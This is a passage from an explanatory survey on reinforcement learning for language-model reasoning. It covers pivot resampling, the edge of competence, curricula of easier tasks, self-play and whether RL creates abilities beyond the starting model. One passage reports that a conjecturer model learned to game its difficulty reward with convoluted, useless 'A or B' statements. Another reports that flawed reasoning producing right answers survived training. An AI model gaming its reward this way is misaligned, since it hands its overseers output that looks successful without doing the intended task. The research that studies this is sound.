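The policy can also supply its own starting points. Guo, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Dense Exploration for LLM Reinforcement Learning via Pivot-Driven Resampling*, return to a point within a failed attempt and generate eight new endings from there. They favour late points, which are hard to reach from the beginning, but also consider how often an attempt can still recover at that depth, which they estimate from past results. On GSM8K, raising the number of ordinary rollouts from 8 to 64 per problem improved a small model's accuracy from 64.1% to 66.2%, while generating new endings raised it to 67.7%. The policy does all the exploration itself, and the method resembles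 Go-Explore's return to archived states. But GSM8K is easy enough that many failed attempts begin well, and the method can help little when every attempt goes wrong at the start.

A known solution can help in that case, but only if the model understands it well enough to continue from a prefix of it. Qu and colleagues expect prefixes to fail on problems that require knowledge the model lacks, and suggest that the model may then have to be trained on the solution itself.

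## Reaching hard tasks through easier ones

Prefixes and hints make a hard task learnable by revealing part of its solution. Practice on easier tasks can also make it learnable, even without a known solution, if what the policy learns transfers to the hard task. We should expect this to work if large gains consist of successive small ones (premise 3).

### The edge of competence

The *edge of competence* is the range of tasks that a policy sometimes solves and sometimes fails. Outside it, nearly all the rollouts for a task get the same reward, so there is little difference in reward to learn from. If a policy solves a task 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 16 rollouts is about 15%. That chance falls to 1.6% at a success rate of 0.1%, and to 0.0016% at one in a million. Likewise, if the policy solves a task 99% of the time, only about 15% of groups of 16 rollouts contain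 a failure.

For a strong model, most of the available problems lie outside this range. In *MagicBeanStalk*, Lu, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b eight attempts at each of about 78,000 mathematics problems from common training sets. It had mixed results on 12.2% of them, failed 6.3% every time, and solved the rest every time. In a smaller comparison, training on 862 problems with mixed results worked better than training on 6,922 problems representative of the whole collection.

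Which problems a model can solve also depends on the test conditions. On a harder subset, raising the response limit from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens cut the share of problems that gpt-oss-120b never solved from 33.1% to 10.6%. A model that fails a problem eight times may still have a modest success rate on it.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tested how much the difficulty of the training problems matters. They trained a model with 100 million parameters from scratch on computer-generated word problems that needed 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then applied GRPO with problems from one of four difficulty ranges, and counted an attempt as correct only if every step was right. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the starting model occasionally solved, raised pass@128 both in that range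 and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the starting model almost never solved. Training on much harder problems, or on ones that pretraining had already covered, brought no comparable gain. This is good evidence for premise 3, although the model was tiny and the harder problems were harder only because they needed more operations.

Two further experiments show what a model needs before it can reach hard tasks through easier ones. Zhang and colleagues changed the setting of the word problems, for example from a zoo to a school, and varied how often the new setting appeared in pretraining. Reinforcement learning in the new setting failed when none or only 0.1% of the pretraining examples used it. When 1% did, reinforcement learning succeeded even on problems with 20 operations, although those pretraining examples were all simple two-operation problems.

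The other experiment divided a fixed computing budget between mid-training and reinforcement learning, both on problems with 11 to 14 operations. Allocating 20% to reinforcement learning gave the best pass@1 on those problems, while allocating 80% worked better on problems with 15 to 20 operations. Supervised practice thus used compute more efficiently to build reliability near the limit of the model's ability, while exploration helped more on harder problems.

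### A graph puzzle that four methods could not start

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied a task well beyond the edge of what their starting model could do. The task uses a star graph, which has a centre node with several branches. The model receives a list of connections and the end point of one branch, and has to write out the path from the centre to that end point. The list doesn't show directly which branch is correct, so the model has to search the branches in its reasoning before it answers. The hard version has ten branches with ten nodes each, and the starting model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, produced no correct path on it.

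They tried four methods:

- Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation.
- VinePPO, which estimates the value of each reasoning step by generating several continuations from it.
- Progress rewards, which make a similar estimate using a second model, called the prover.
- Best-of-N fine-tuning, which trains the model to get at least one of N attempts right.

All four methods solved graphs with three branches of three nodes, where the starting model succeeded about 20% of the time. All four scored zero on the hard graphs, even though Prakash and Buvanesh ran VinePPO and progress rewards for about five times as long as the others.

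Both of those methods are meant to give feedback on every step. They score a step by how much it changes the chance of success:

$$A_{\text{step}} = V(\text{after the step}) - V(\text{before the step})$$

V is the share of continuations that reach the correct answer. If no continuation ever does, V is zero before and after every step, so the advantage is also zero. The dense, step-by-step feedback therefore depends entirely on some continuations reaching the correct answer.

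Prakash and Buvanesh then used provers that could already solve most of the hard graphs. About half of the step scores were now nonzero (60% with the better prover), but the model still learned nothing useful and often ended up repeating characters. They suspect that the provers behaved too differently from the model being trained. A step that helps a competent prover may not help a model that can't continue from it.

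Best-of-N fine-tuning failed for a different reason. It penalises each failed answer very heavily when failure is almost certain, so the outputs degenerated. It failed even on graphs with five branches of five nodes, which Dr. GRPO could learn.

Training succeeded when half of the training set consisted of these five-by-five graphs, with no change to Dr. GRPO. The resulting model solved about 85% of the ten-by-ten graphs. A model trained only on five-by-five graphs solved about 65% of them without ever attempting one in training, so most of the improvement came from generalisation. Premise 4 has to allow for this, since the exploration that mattered took place on a different task.

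Other easy graphs did not help. With two branches of five nodes, the model learned to check two branches and then answer. With five branches of two nodes, it learned to look up the answer directly in the list of connections. Both shortcuts work on the easy graphs but fail on the hard ones. The training reward levelled off near 0.5, the score for solving the easy half of the mixture and none of the hard half.

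Mixing all four kinds of graph in equal parts worked again, presumably because both shortcuts fail on the five-by-five graphs. Prakash and Buvanesh therefore recommend including every available difficulty instead of guessing the right one. Their evidence comes from one small model and one kind of puzzle, and the recommendation depends on the mixture containing useful tasks.

### Why the spacing of difficulties matters

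A mixture of difficulties can act as a curriculum even if nobody puts the tasks in order. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) use a simplified transformer to explain how in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*. The transformer starts from a known state, applies L given operations in order and reports the final state, like someone following L instructions for turning a Rubik's cube. The reward is 1 if the final state is correct and 0 otherwise. The model can already carry out any single operation, but it has to learn which instruction to look up at each step.

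Write Δ for how much more likely the model is to apply the right operation than an unrelated one, and d for the number of possible states. Under mild conditions, the success rate and the slope that drives learning are approximately

$$J_L \approx \frac{1}{d} + \Big(1 - \frac{1}{d}\Big)\Delta^L, \qquad \text{slope} \propto \Delta^L (1 - \Delta)$$

A weak model learns almost nothing from long problems because Δ^L is close to zero, and any model learns almost nothing from problems it has mastered because 1 − Δ is close to zero. The table gives Δ^L(1 − Δ) for four lengths, using the same Δ for each. In the full theoretical model, Δ is lower for longer problems because they contain more instructions to confuse.

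| Δ | L = 5 | L = 15 | L = 45 | L = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.00002 | about 10^−14 | about 10^−151 |
| 0.9 | 0.059 | 0.021 | 0.0009 | about 10^−24 |
| 0.99 | 0.0095 | 0.0086 | 0.0064 | 0.00007 |

At a Δ of 0.5, only the five-step problems provide a learning signal. Training on them raises Δ, and by 0.9 the 15-step problems provide a strong signal and the 45-step problems a weak one. Each longer set of problems starts to provide signal before the signal from the shorter set runs out. If there are only 5-step and 500-step problems, training on the short ones alone has to raise Δ to about 0.99, even as their signal shrinks. During that time the success rate is already high on the short problems and still close to zero on the long ones, so the reward curves hardly show that the network is still learning.

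Huang and colleagues prove that outcome rewards are enough to learn problems up to some critical length C. From an untrained start, the gradient is exponentially small for problems more than twice as long, though supervised training on each step still works. In a mixture where each length is R times the one before, the plateau between two lengths has a duration that scales as

$$d^{\,C-1} \ \text{ for very large } R, \qquad \text{at most } d^{\,\frac{CR}{C+R} - 1} \ \text{ for moderate } R$$

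leaving out factors that are the same in both cases. If C is 10 and each length is double the last, the exponent falls from 9 to about 0.7.

A small network was trained on a simple version of the task, with mixtures of problem lengths. With lengths of 5, 15 and 45, progress on each length carried over to the next. With lengths of 5 and 35, performance on the longer problems stayed near zero throughout.

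Huang and colleagues also trained language models to multiply two N-digit numbers. When trained on only three-digit or only four-digit problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct exceeded 90% accuracy within 100 steps. When trained on only five-digit problems, it scored zero for all 1,000 steps. The researchers then compared a mixture of every length from three to nine digits with a mixture of only three, six and nine digits. In the first mixture, accuracy on each length improved soon after accuracy on the length before it, and the model learned to solve some nine-digit problems. In the second, progress on six-digit problems stalled for a long time, and accuracy on nine-digit problems stayed at zero. Nine-digit problems made up a seventh of the first mixture and a third of the second, so extra practice on them can't explain the first mixture's better result.

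A similar comparison with Qwen3-4B-Base is harder to interpret because its widely spaced mixture also contained much longer problems. The theory covers only differences in length, but in practice harder problems often require different knowledge or a new idea.

### Sudden learning after a long plateau

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, found a particularly abrupt jump. Their task comes from Manufactoria, a puzzle game about building factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a small programming language for the puzzles, so that no model could have seen solutions in pretraining. In one family of puzzles, the factory has to accept every tape that contains a given sequence of colours. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these in 128 attempts, and training it with GRPO and a pass-or-fail reward brought no improvement.

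They then spent about 100 steps rewarding the share of test cases passed. This raised the rate of complete solutions from zero to less than 1%. After they switched back to the pass-or-fail reward, the rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose rapidly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this pattern *grokking*, a term for delayed and sudden improvement in supervised learning.

The jump may be consistent with premise 3. Each step used 768 rollouts, so 450 steps produced about 346,000. Even an average success rate of 0.1% would give training some 350 successes to reinforce. A success rate that starts at 0.01% and doubles every 50 steps takes more than 300 steps to reach 1%, then fewer than 300 to reach 50%. In the earlier three-behaviour example, the best behaviour also grew at a constant rate but seemed to appear suddenly. Sun and colleagues describe the jump as the moment when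 the model discovers the key strategy. To distinguish a discovery from steady growth, one would need to track the success rate on a logarithmic scale during the plateau.

A long plateau is therefore weak evidence that a run has failed, though waiting doesn't always help. In *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026), ordinary GRPO training raised pass@8 to about 24% on 147 problems that Qwen3-1.7B had failed 64 times each. Pass@8 reached that level within 400 steps and then stopped rising. After 1,200 steps, more than three-quarters of the problems were still unsolved.

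### Opponents and problems at the right level

In a two-player game, a learner can find tasks at the edge of its competence by playing against copies of itself, which is called *self-play*. Under the Elo rating system used in chess, a player rated 2,000 points below an opponent can expect to score about one point in 100,000 games, so a beginner who trains only against a champion almost never receives a useful reward. Against an opponent rated 100 points higher, the expected score is 36%, so the beginner can learn from each of twenty opponents if each is rated 100 points above the last. In self-play, the opponent is always as strong as the learner because the two improve together.

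The best-known case is DeepMind's AlphaZero, described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). It started from random play, given only the rules, and within a day it was stronger than the leading programs at chess, shogi and Go. It examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, compared with 70 million for the program Stockfish, so search speed can't explain its strength. Before each move, AlphaZero searched likely continuations, and training moved the network towards the moves this search selected. Its exploration policy was therefore always somewhat better than the network alone, as premise 4 requires.

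According to *Learning to Play* (2026), curricula were not popular in AI, because well-ordered training tasks are hard to find, until the success of self-play revived interest in them. Current systems often choose the learner's opponent from several of its past versions. In *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026), an opponent that the learner beats with probability p gets a weight of p(1 − p), which is again the variance of the reward. The system makes 10% of its choices uniformly at random. In the rest, an evenly matched opponent is about 25 times as likely to be chosen as one that the learner beats 99% of the time.

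In mathematics, where there is no opponent to play against, one model can set problems for another. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* on 3,323 theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. For each unsolved theorem, a *conjecturer* writes a simpler related statement, and a *solver* tries to prove both. The conjecturer gets no reward if the solver always fails or if the statement is among the easiest 30% in the batch. Otherwise, its reward rises with the statement's difficulty.

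With only this reward, the conjecturer learned to write convoluted statements that were hard but useless, and more than 80% of them had conclusions of the form "A or B". Bailey and colleagues therefore multiplied the reward by a score for relevance and clarity from a third model, the *guide*. They estimate that the method with the guide would eventually solve 7% more of the theorems than their best ordinary reinforcement learning. After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter solver had proved more theorems than a 671-billion-parameter model did in four attempts each. The comparison is uneven because the smaller model's run used 6.3 million generations, or about 1,900 per theorem. But ordinary reinforcement learning with the same small model levelled off at fewer theorems, so the intermediate problems did help.

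SOAR, a method summarised in *CompassPlay* (2026), trains a copy of the solver on a batch of proposed problems, tests the copy on hard problems and rewards the proposer for the copy's improvement. This measures the problems' usefulness more directly than a judge's opinion of their relevance, but each reward requires a set of short training runs.

Lu and colleagues built intermediate problems with the help of stronger models. They first showed gpt-oss-120b a simpler subproblem, with a worked solution, for each of 98 problems it had failed every time. It then solved 78 of the 98 at least once, and its average accuracy rose from 0% to 46.9%. Their full method breaks a hard problem into subproblems, writes new versions of the simplest ones and combines these into new problems of suitable difficulty. Training on these new problems raised gpt-oss-120b's average on eight mathematics benchmarks from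 61.2% to 69.8%, a gain of 8.6 points. Training on the original 78,000 problems added only 1.1 points, and training on the best selection from them added 5.8.

When Lu and colleagues simply asked a strong model for variations on hard problems, training on those of suitable difficulty worked no better than training on the originals. Many of the variations made only superficial changes. *Asking the Right Questions* (2026) examined which simpler questions helped most with 100 competition problems. Most of the best questions reduced the problem's scale or simplified its constraints, and very few were a different kind of question that used the same technique.

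### Why easy problems sometimes help and sometimes hurt

Qu and colleagues found that easy mathematics problems held back progress on hard ones, and attributed this to ray interference. Their finding seems to conflict with the star-graph result, but the experiments differ in several ways.

| Hard task | Easier tasks | Hard task alone | With the easier tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star graph, 10 branches of 10 nodes | 5 branches of 5 nodes | No success | About 85% solved |
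| Star graph, 10 branches of 10 nodes | 2 branches of 5, or 5 branches of 2 | No success | No help |
| Manufactoria, detecting a colour sequence | Matching colour patterns | No success | Nearly all solved |
| Manufactoria, detecting a colour sequence | Reading colours as binary numbers | No success | Low success rate |
| 256 hard mathematics problems | 256 problems with a 30% success rate | 13.55% | 8.22% |

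One difference is whether the model could learn the hard task without help. Qu and colleagues' model already made progress when trained on the hard problems alone, so adding easy ones could slow it down. On the ten-by-ten graphs, the model made no progress without help, so easier tasks could not slow it down.

The easier task also has to exercise the skill that the hard one requires. The two Manufactoria rows come from a curriculum experiment by Sun and colleagues, who trained the model on basic puzzles, then on one of two intermediate families of about equal difficulty, then on the target. Colour patterns helped because matching a pattern and detecting a sequence require similar programs, whereas reading a tape as a binary number requires a different one.

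Qu and colleagues' experiment with one hard and one easy problem supports the same conclusion. The related and unrelated easy problems had similar starting success rates, so difficulty can't explain why they interfered to different degrees. Qu and colleagues give conflicting accounts of whether the related problem slightly sped up learning or still slowed it. They measured relatedness by how similar the problem texts were. This is a crude guide, since the star graphs with shortcuts taught the wrong procedure despite looking almost the same as the ones that helped.

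The size of the gap in difficulty probably matters as well. Qu and colleagues' mixture had no problems between the hard ones and those with a 30% success rate. When they replaced the 30% problems with ones that had a success rate of about 60%, the model solved even fewer of the hard problems. Huang and colleagues' theory would predict this, although nobody has varied spacing and similarity separately on real mathematics problems.

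Hard problems can also interfere with learning from easier ones. In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 29.0% on level 4 of the MATH benchmark after training on levels 1 to 3, but only 12.5% after training on all five levels. An unstable run may explain part of this gap, since the rewards fluctuated strongly. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) reports a milder effect with Qwen3-8B-Base. Training on medium programming questions gave the best results on both medium and hard tests, while training on hard questions was much slower.

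These results support different task mixtures at different stages. When a task gives no successes, a broad and closely spaced set of related tasks is a reasonable choice, as Prakash and Buvanesh recommend. Once the hard task produces successes, problems that the model has nearly mastered mostly use up rollouts and may interfere. Zhang and colleagues suggest retesting the problems periodically, because the edge of the model's ability moves as it improves.

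### When every intermediate step scores worse

Sometimes no series of worthwhile intermediate steps leads to the better behaviour. Suppose a program passes half of its tests, for a reward of 0.5. A better version needs a new data format and new code to read it. With both changes the program passes every test, but with only one it passes none.

Suppose the model makes each change independently 20% of the time, so 4% of its attempts are perfect. If it changes the format, it earns 1 with probability 0.2, an average of 0.2. If it leaves the format alone, it earns 0.5 with probability 0.8, an average of 0.4. Training therefore discourages changing the format, although the best program requires it. But when the model does change the format, training encourages it to change the code as well. The outcome depends on which effect is faster.

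With the exact softmax gradient, if the probability of changing the format starts at 20%, it drops to about 10% and then recovers, and the model settles on the better program. If it starts at 2%, it falls much faster than the model learns the second change, and recovery takes more than a hundred billion units of time. With the same start, recovery would have taken only about 1,400 units if the half-changed programs had scored 0.5 instead of zero. The best program initially appears in one attempt in 2,500 with either score, so the difference in time comes from the reward for the half-changed programs.

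The first of these runs succeeds without a series of improving programs, because the model sometimes reaches a solution directly. Premise 3 is therefore better understood as a claim about probabilities than as one about the quality of successive solutions.

When the leap is too rare, training has to preserve, supply or reward the intermediate step. Go-Explore stores every new state, whatever its score. A prefix can start the model after that step, in this case with the new format already in place. An easier task can reward the intermediate behaviour directly, as the five-by-five graphs rewarded searching several branches. A separate exercise in changing data formats could do the same here, though someone would have to think to include it.

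A suitable easier task may not exist, or nobody may know what it is. Sun and colleagues tried a harder Manufactoria family on which even partial credit failed. The share of tests passed rose a little and then levelled off, and the model never produced a complete solution. They conclude that a large collection of problems doesn't always contain a natural progression towards its hardest problems, and that adding loosely related tasks doesn't reliably create one.

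## Does reinforcement learning go beyond what the starting model could do?

In Prakash and Buvanesh's star-graph experiment, a model that had produced no correct path on the hardest graphs solved about 85% of them after practising on a mixture with easier ones. Whether this counts as a new capability depends on what the starting model could have done with more attempts. Researchers have argued about this since 2025, partly because they use the same words for three different claims:

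- *Selecting*, or elicitation: training makes solutions that the starting model already produces more reliable.
- *Combining*: training teaches the model to use skills together that it previously used only separately.
- *Creating*: training leads to solutions that the starting model would practically never produce.

These claims can overlap, because combining refers to what a solution consists of and creating refers to how rare it was before training. A model that can count multiples and subtract overlaps might use the two skills together in 5% of its attempts or in one in a billion. Training it to do so reliably counts as combining in both cases, but as creating only in the second.

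### Why "never" needs a number of attempts

Some papers ask whether a solution lies outside the starting model's *support*, meaning the model gives it a probability of exactly zero. As Li and Liu point out, hardly any text meets that condition, so a practical test has to set a number of attempts. (Sampling software can also set some probabilities to zero. The common top-p setting keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a total probability such as 95%.) Qu treats pass@k at large k only as a stand-in for the model's support.

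If a model fails a problem k times in a row, we can be about 95% confident that its success rate is below 3/k. For 64 attempts the limit is nearly 5%, and for 1,024 attempts it is about 0.3%.

Training can find much rarer solutions because it samples many problems. Suppose each of 1,000 similar problems has a success rate of one in 10,000. A test with 1,024 attempts at one problem has only about a 10% chance of finding a solution. A training run with 16 rollouts per problem and ten passes through the data makes 160,000 rollouts, which would include about 16 successes at the starting rate. If those successes help with the other problems, the model may learn to solve nearly all of them. Comparing the starting and trained models at 1,024 attempts per problem would then show creation on about 900 problems, even though training began with successes that the starting model sampled, as premise 4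 requires.

### Curves that cross

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case for selection alone. It compares models' performance on three kinds of task before and after reinforcement learning.

| Task | Starting models | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters), Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K, MATH-500, Minerva, OlympiadBench, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 |
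| Programming | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
| Mathematics with images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MathVista, MathVision |

Most of the trained models were public ones that other groups had made with GRPO. On the mathematics tests, k went up to 128 for GSM8K, MATH-500 and Minerva, and up to 1,024 for AIME and AMC. Both models in each pair got the same prompts, which contained no worked examples.

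With one attempt per problem, the trained models did better than their starting models. As the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the starting models overtook them. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter starting model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Two stronger public models, Oat-Zero and DAPO, led their starting models by nearly 30 points on AIME 2024 with one attempt, but fell behind them with many attempts.

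The 7-billion-parameter starting model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once. After training, it solved 19, all among the original 23. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved one that the starting model had not, but failed to solve four that the starting model had.

Yue and colleagues also ran their own training on 2,000 competition problems. The table gives the results of GRPO on 821 separate test problems.

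| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss in pass@256 came afterwards. In a comparison of six algorithms, however, PPO, RLOO and Reinforce++ reached a pass@256 of 69.2% to 69.7%, level with the starting model. Entropy collapse explains only part of the loss, because raising the trained model's temperature to match the starting model's entropy closed only a little of the gap.

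Each step of this training run used 128 problems with 8 rollouts each, so 450 steps come to about 230 rollouts per training problem, slightly fewer than the 256 attempts in the test. Training was therefore unlikely to find a solution to a problem that the starting model would fail 256 times, unless success on other problems helped. The experiment is good evidence that ordinary runs mostly select among solutions the starting model can already produce, but it is little evidence about runs that explore much more.

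Yue and colleagues also measured how predictable the starting model found the trained model's answers, using *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step. On two AIME problems, the starting model found these answers about as predictable as its own more typical ones. This supports the view that training selects among answers the starting model could already produce, but perplexity averages over tokens, so it can hide a few very unlikely ones that make the whole answer improbable. In a 1,000-token solution where every token has a probability of 90%, cutting five of those probabilities to 1% raises the perplexity only from 1.11 to 1.14 but makes the whole solution about six billion times less likely.

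DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by *distillation*, which is supervised training on a stronger model's solutions. It used long solutions from its much larger R1 model, and the resulting model clearly beat the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B at every k that Yue and colleagues tested. The smaller network could therefore learn to solve more problems than it did under reinforcement learning, which suggests that exploration, not network size, had limited it. But DeepSeek had trained R1 itself with reinforcement learning, so some of the smaller model's gain may have come from reinforcement learning on the larger one.

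Two reports from late 2026 agree with Yue and colleagues' main result, but each adds only weak evidence. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that Qwen3-14B's pass@1 rose by 2.1 points while its pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. On a 30-problem test, the size of one AIME, that would be a drop from 20 solved problems to 19. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before training, when it always chose the most likely token, and got right after training. The starting model solved all 29 within 64 samples. But 23.5% of its single samples on these problems were already correct, so they were never good candidates for a new capability. The same work finds that short training mostly fixes the format of answers, while longer training adds a modest gain in reasoning.

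### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Lucky guesses can raise pass@k on AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Random guessing would find the correct answer within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time.

Yue and colleagues knew of this problem and read some of the solutions themselves. Among the hardest GSM8K problems that the starting model solved, 24 of 25 had at least one correct answer with sound reasoning. On AIME, 5 of 6 did, excluding one unclear case.

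Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, checked the reasoning on a much larger scale, using a language model to judge each solution several times. Their measure, CoT-pass@k, is the same as pass@k except that an attempt succeeds only if both the answer and the chain of thought (the reasoning the model writes before its answer) are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which other researchers had trained from it. On ordinary pass@k, the starting model again overtook the trained model as k grew. On CoT-pass@k, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The gap was especially large on AIME 2025, whose problems appeared after the starting model's training data ended. There was little difference on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, which the starting model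 could already solve with sound reasoning in a few attempts. Training brought no improvement on Minerva, which contains many physics problems.

This is a serious objection to counting correct answers, but it depends on the judgements of a model with only 8 billion parameters, which had to assess long solutions from models four times its size. The gap remained when every judgement had to be favourable, so inconsistent judging doesn't explain it, but a shared bias towards the trained model's style could still explain it. Luck is also a weaker explanation for the programming results, where Yue and colleagues found the same crossing, because a wrong program rarely passes a full set of tests. However, Wen and colleagues cite a conflicting result from AceReason-Nemotron's developers, whose model kept its lead on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench as k increased.

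Wen and colleagues also offer a reason why rewarding only answers should improve reasoning. Let s be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning leads to the right answer, and β the same chance for unsound reasoning. With large groups, the average GRPO advantage of an attempt with sound reasoning is

$$\frac{(1-s)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the reward. It is positive whenever α is greater than β, so training favours sound reasoning on average. But the theorem compares it with all unsound reasoning, including the attempts that reach wrong answers. Flawed reasoning that reliably gives the right answer can survive, and it did in Wen and colleagues' own training run. After 180 steps the model answered most of the easier training problems correctly almost every time, but many of those correct answers still rested on flawed reasoning.

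### Longer training and harder tests

Another reply is that most training runs stop too soon. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues argue that prolonged training can let a model solve problems it couldn't before. According to Wen and colleagues, *ProRL* suggests that earlier experiments covered only one subject and ended before real exploration could begin. *ProRL* reports new patterns of reasoning but also some loss in pass@k. In Yue and colleagues' run, pass@k at large k fell as training went on, but the run used only mathematics problems, so it doesn't test the proposal to train longer on more varied tasks.

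Testing whether any such method goes beyond its starting model requires problems that the starting model can't solve by repeated sampling. Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of these problems in *MATH-Beyond*. They began with 53,682 school-level competition problems and removed those with ambiguous formats or answers that were hard to check automatically. They then dropped every problem that a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model solved within 16 attempts and took a random sample of the rest. To exclude problems with wrong answer keys, they kept only those for which GPT-5-Mini or o4-mini-high reached the listed answer within two attempts.

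Finally, they tested a range of open models with up to 8 billion parameters on the remaining problems, giving each model 1,024 attempts per problem. At least one model failed on 181 of the problems, and all eleven starting models failed on 41. They also list separately the problems each starting model failed, and count any success on that list by a trained version of that model as an expansion.

This definition is generous, because even an unchanged model could appear to have expanded. If a model's success rate on a problem is one in 1,000, it has about a 36% chance of failing 1,024 times in a row, and then a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 1,024 attempts. Even so, the model from *ProRL* and another trained model, DeepScaleR-1.5B, did poorly. Part of the benchmark comes from the DeepScaleR problem collection, so DeepScaleR-1.5B had probably practised on some of the problems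 it failed. Two newer models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, did better, which Mayilvahanan and colleagues attribute to a closer match with the data these models had learned from.

The results are evidence against the claim that existing training methods had greatly widened the range of problems small models could solve, but they don't show that reinforcement learning can't do this, since outcome rewards give no direction on a problem until some attempt succeeds.

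### Selecting tokens and selecting solutions

In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) use individual token choices to argue that reinforcement learning selects from what the starting model could already do. They had starting models write answers to 500 mathematics problems and, at each position, compared the starting model's most likely next token with its trained version's. Across four pairs of models, the two disagreed at only about 1% to 4% of positions. Where they disagreed, the trained model's choice ranked about second, on average, among the starting model's choices. It fell outside the starting model's top five at no more than 0.12% of positions. The disagreements clustered where the starting model was most uncertain.

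They then inserted the trained model's choice wherever the two disagreed, and the starting model's accuracy rose to exactly that of the trained model. This match is almost guaranteed, because the starting model already makes the same choices everywhere else, so the resulting text is the trained model's answer. But the experiment does show how few choices separate the two answers.

Reinforcement learning can create a new solution by selecting among tokens the starting model already produces, because several plausible choices can add up to a solution that the starting model would almost never produce. Suppose a 1,000-token solution differs from the starting model's usual output at 20 positions, and the starting model gives the better token a 20% chance at each. It would make all 20 choices about once in 95 trillion attempts. The real figure is probably much less extreme, because some of the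 choices don't affect the answer and other correct solutions exist.

Their second argument is stronger. They sampled 20 rollouts from the starting model on each of 150 problems and kept the 50 problems that had both successes and failures. They then trained a small add-on to the network on these 1,000 rollouts, raising the probability of uncertain tokens in correct answers and lowering it in wrong ones. The table compares this method, ReasonMaxxer, with two publicly available sets of models trained by reinforcement learning. Scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks, and some of the costs are estimates.

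| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Cost | Qwen2.5-32B | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | none | 35.3% | none |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 41.0% | $600 | 40.9% | $5,737 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 48.5% | $6,300 | 43.6% | $103,000 |
| ReasonMaxxer | 47.2% | $5 | 44.0% | $25 |

Akgül and colleagues call the method free of reinforcement learning, although its main update is the policy gradient applied to one fixed batch at selected tokens. Every rollout in that batch came from the starting model, so the method could not find something better and then build on it. Its success therefore suggests that selection accounts for most of the gain in single-attempt accuracy on these benchmarks. The result is not evidence about problems that the starting model always fails, because the method discards them, or about pass@k at large k, because the scores measure single attempts.

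### Agents that search for information

On mathematics problems, a model has only its own reasoning, whereas an agent with a search tool can use one result to decide what to look for next. Zhai and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning can take such an agent beyond what the starting model could do. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 200 questions that required searching a small set of paragraphs. *Comparison* questions required two independent searches. *Bridge* questions, such as one about the nationality of a film's director, required using the first search's result to write the second search.

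Their measure, PASS@(k,T), is pass@k with a limit of T rounds of interaction per attempt. The table shows how many of 100 test questions of each kind the models solved at least once in 64 attempts. Each attempt at a search question could use up to five rounds.

| Questions | Starting model | After training | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Comparison | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
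| Bridge | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

On bridge questions, the trained agent scored slightly lower than the starting model with a single attempt (33.5% against 36.3%), but moved ahead as the number of attempts, k, grew. Yue and colleagues found the opposite pattern. Zhai and colleagues conclude that training widened the range of problems the agent could solve.

The numbers are small, and changes of this size can be noise. On mathematics, which the training did not include, three questions moved in each direction. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22% of the time. Pooling both kinds of search question gives ten gains and two losses, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time. This is moderate evidence of a real gain, but not of one specific to bridge questions, because comparison questions improved just as much.

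Zhai and colleagues attribute the gain to a shift towards strategies the starting model already had. Neither agent benefited much from more than two rounds of search, and training mainly changed how the agent reasoned about the results. Such a shift can still widen the range of questions the model solves within a fixed number of attempts. If training raises the success rate on a question from 1% to 5%, the chance of solving it within 64 attempts rises from 47% to 96%. A single set of 64 attempts can therefore make it look as if training created a new ability, even though it only made existing strategies more frequent.

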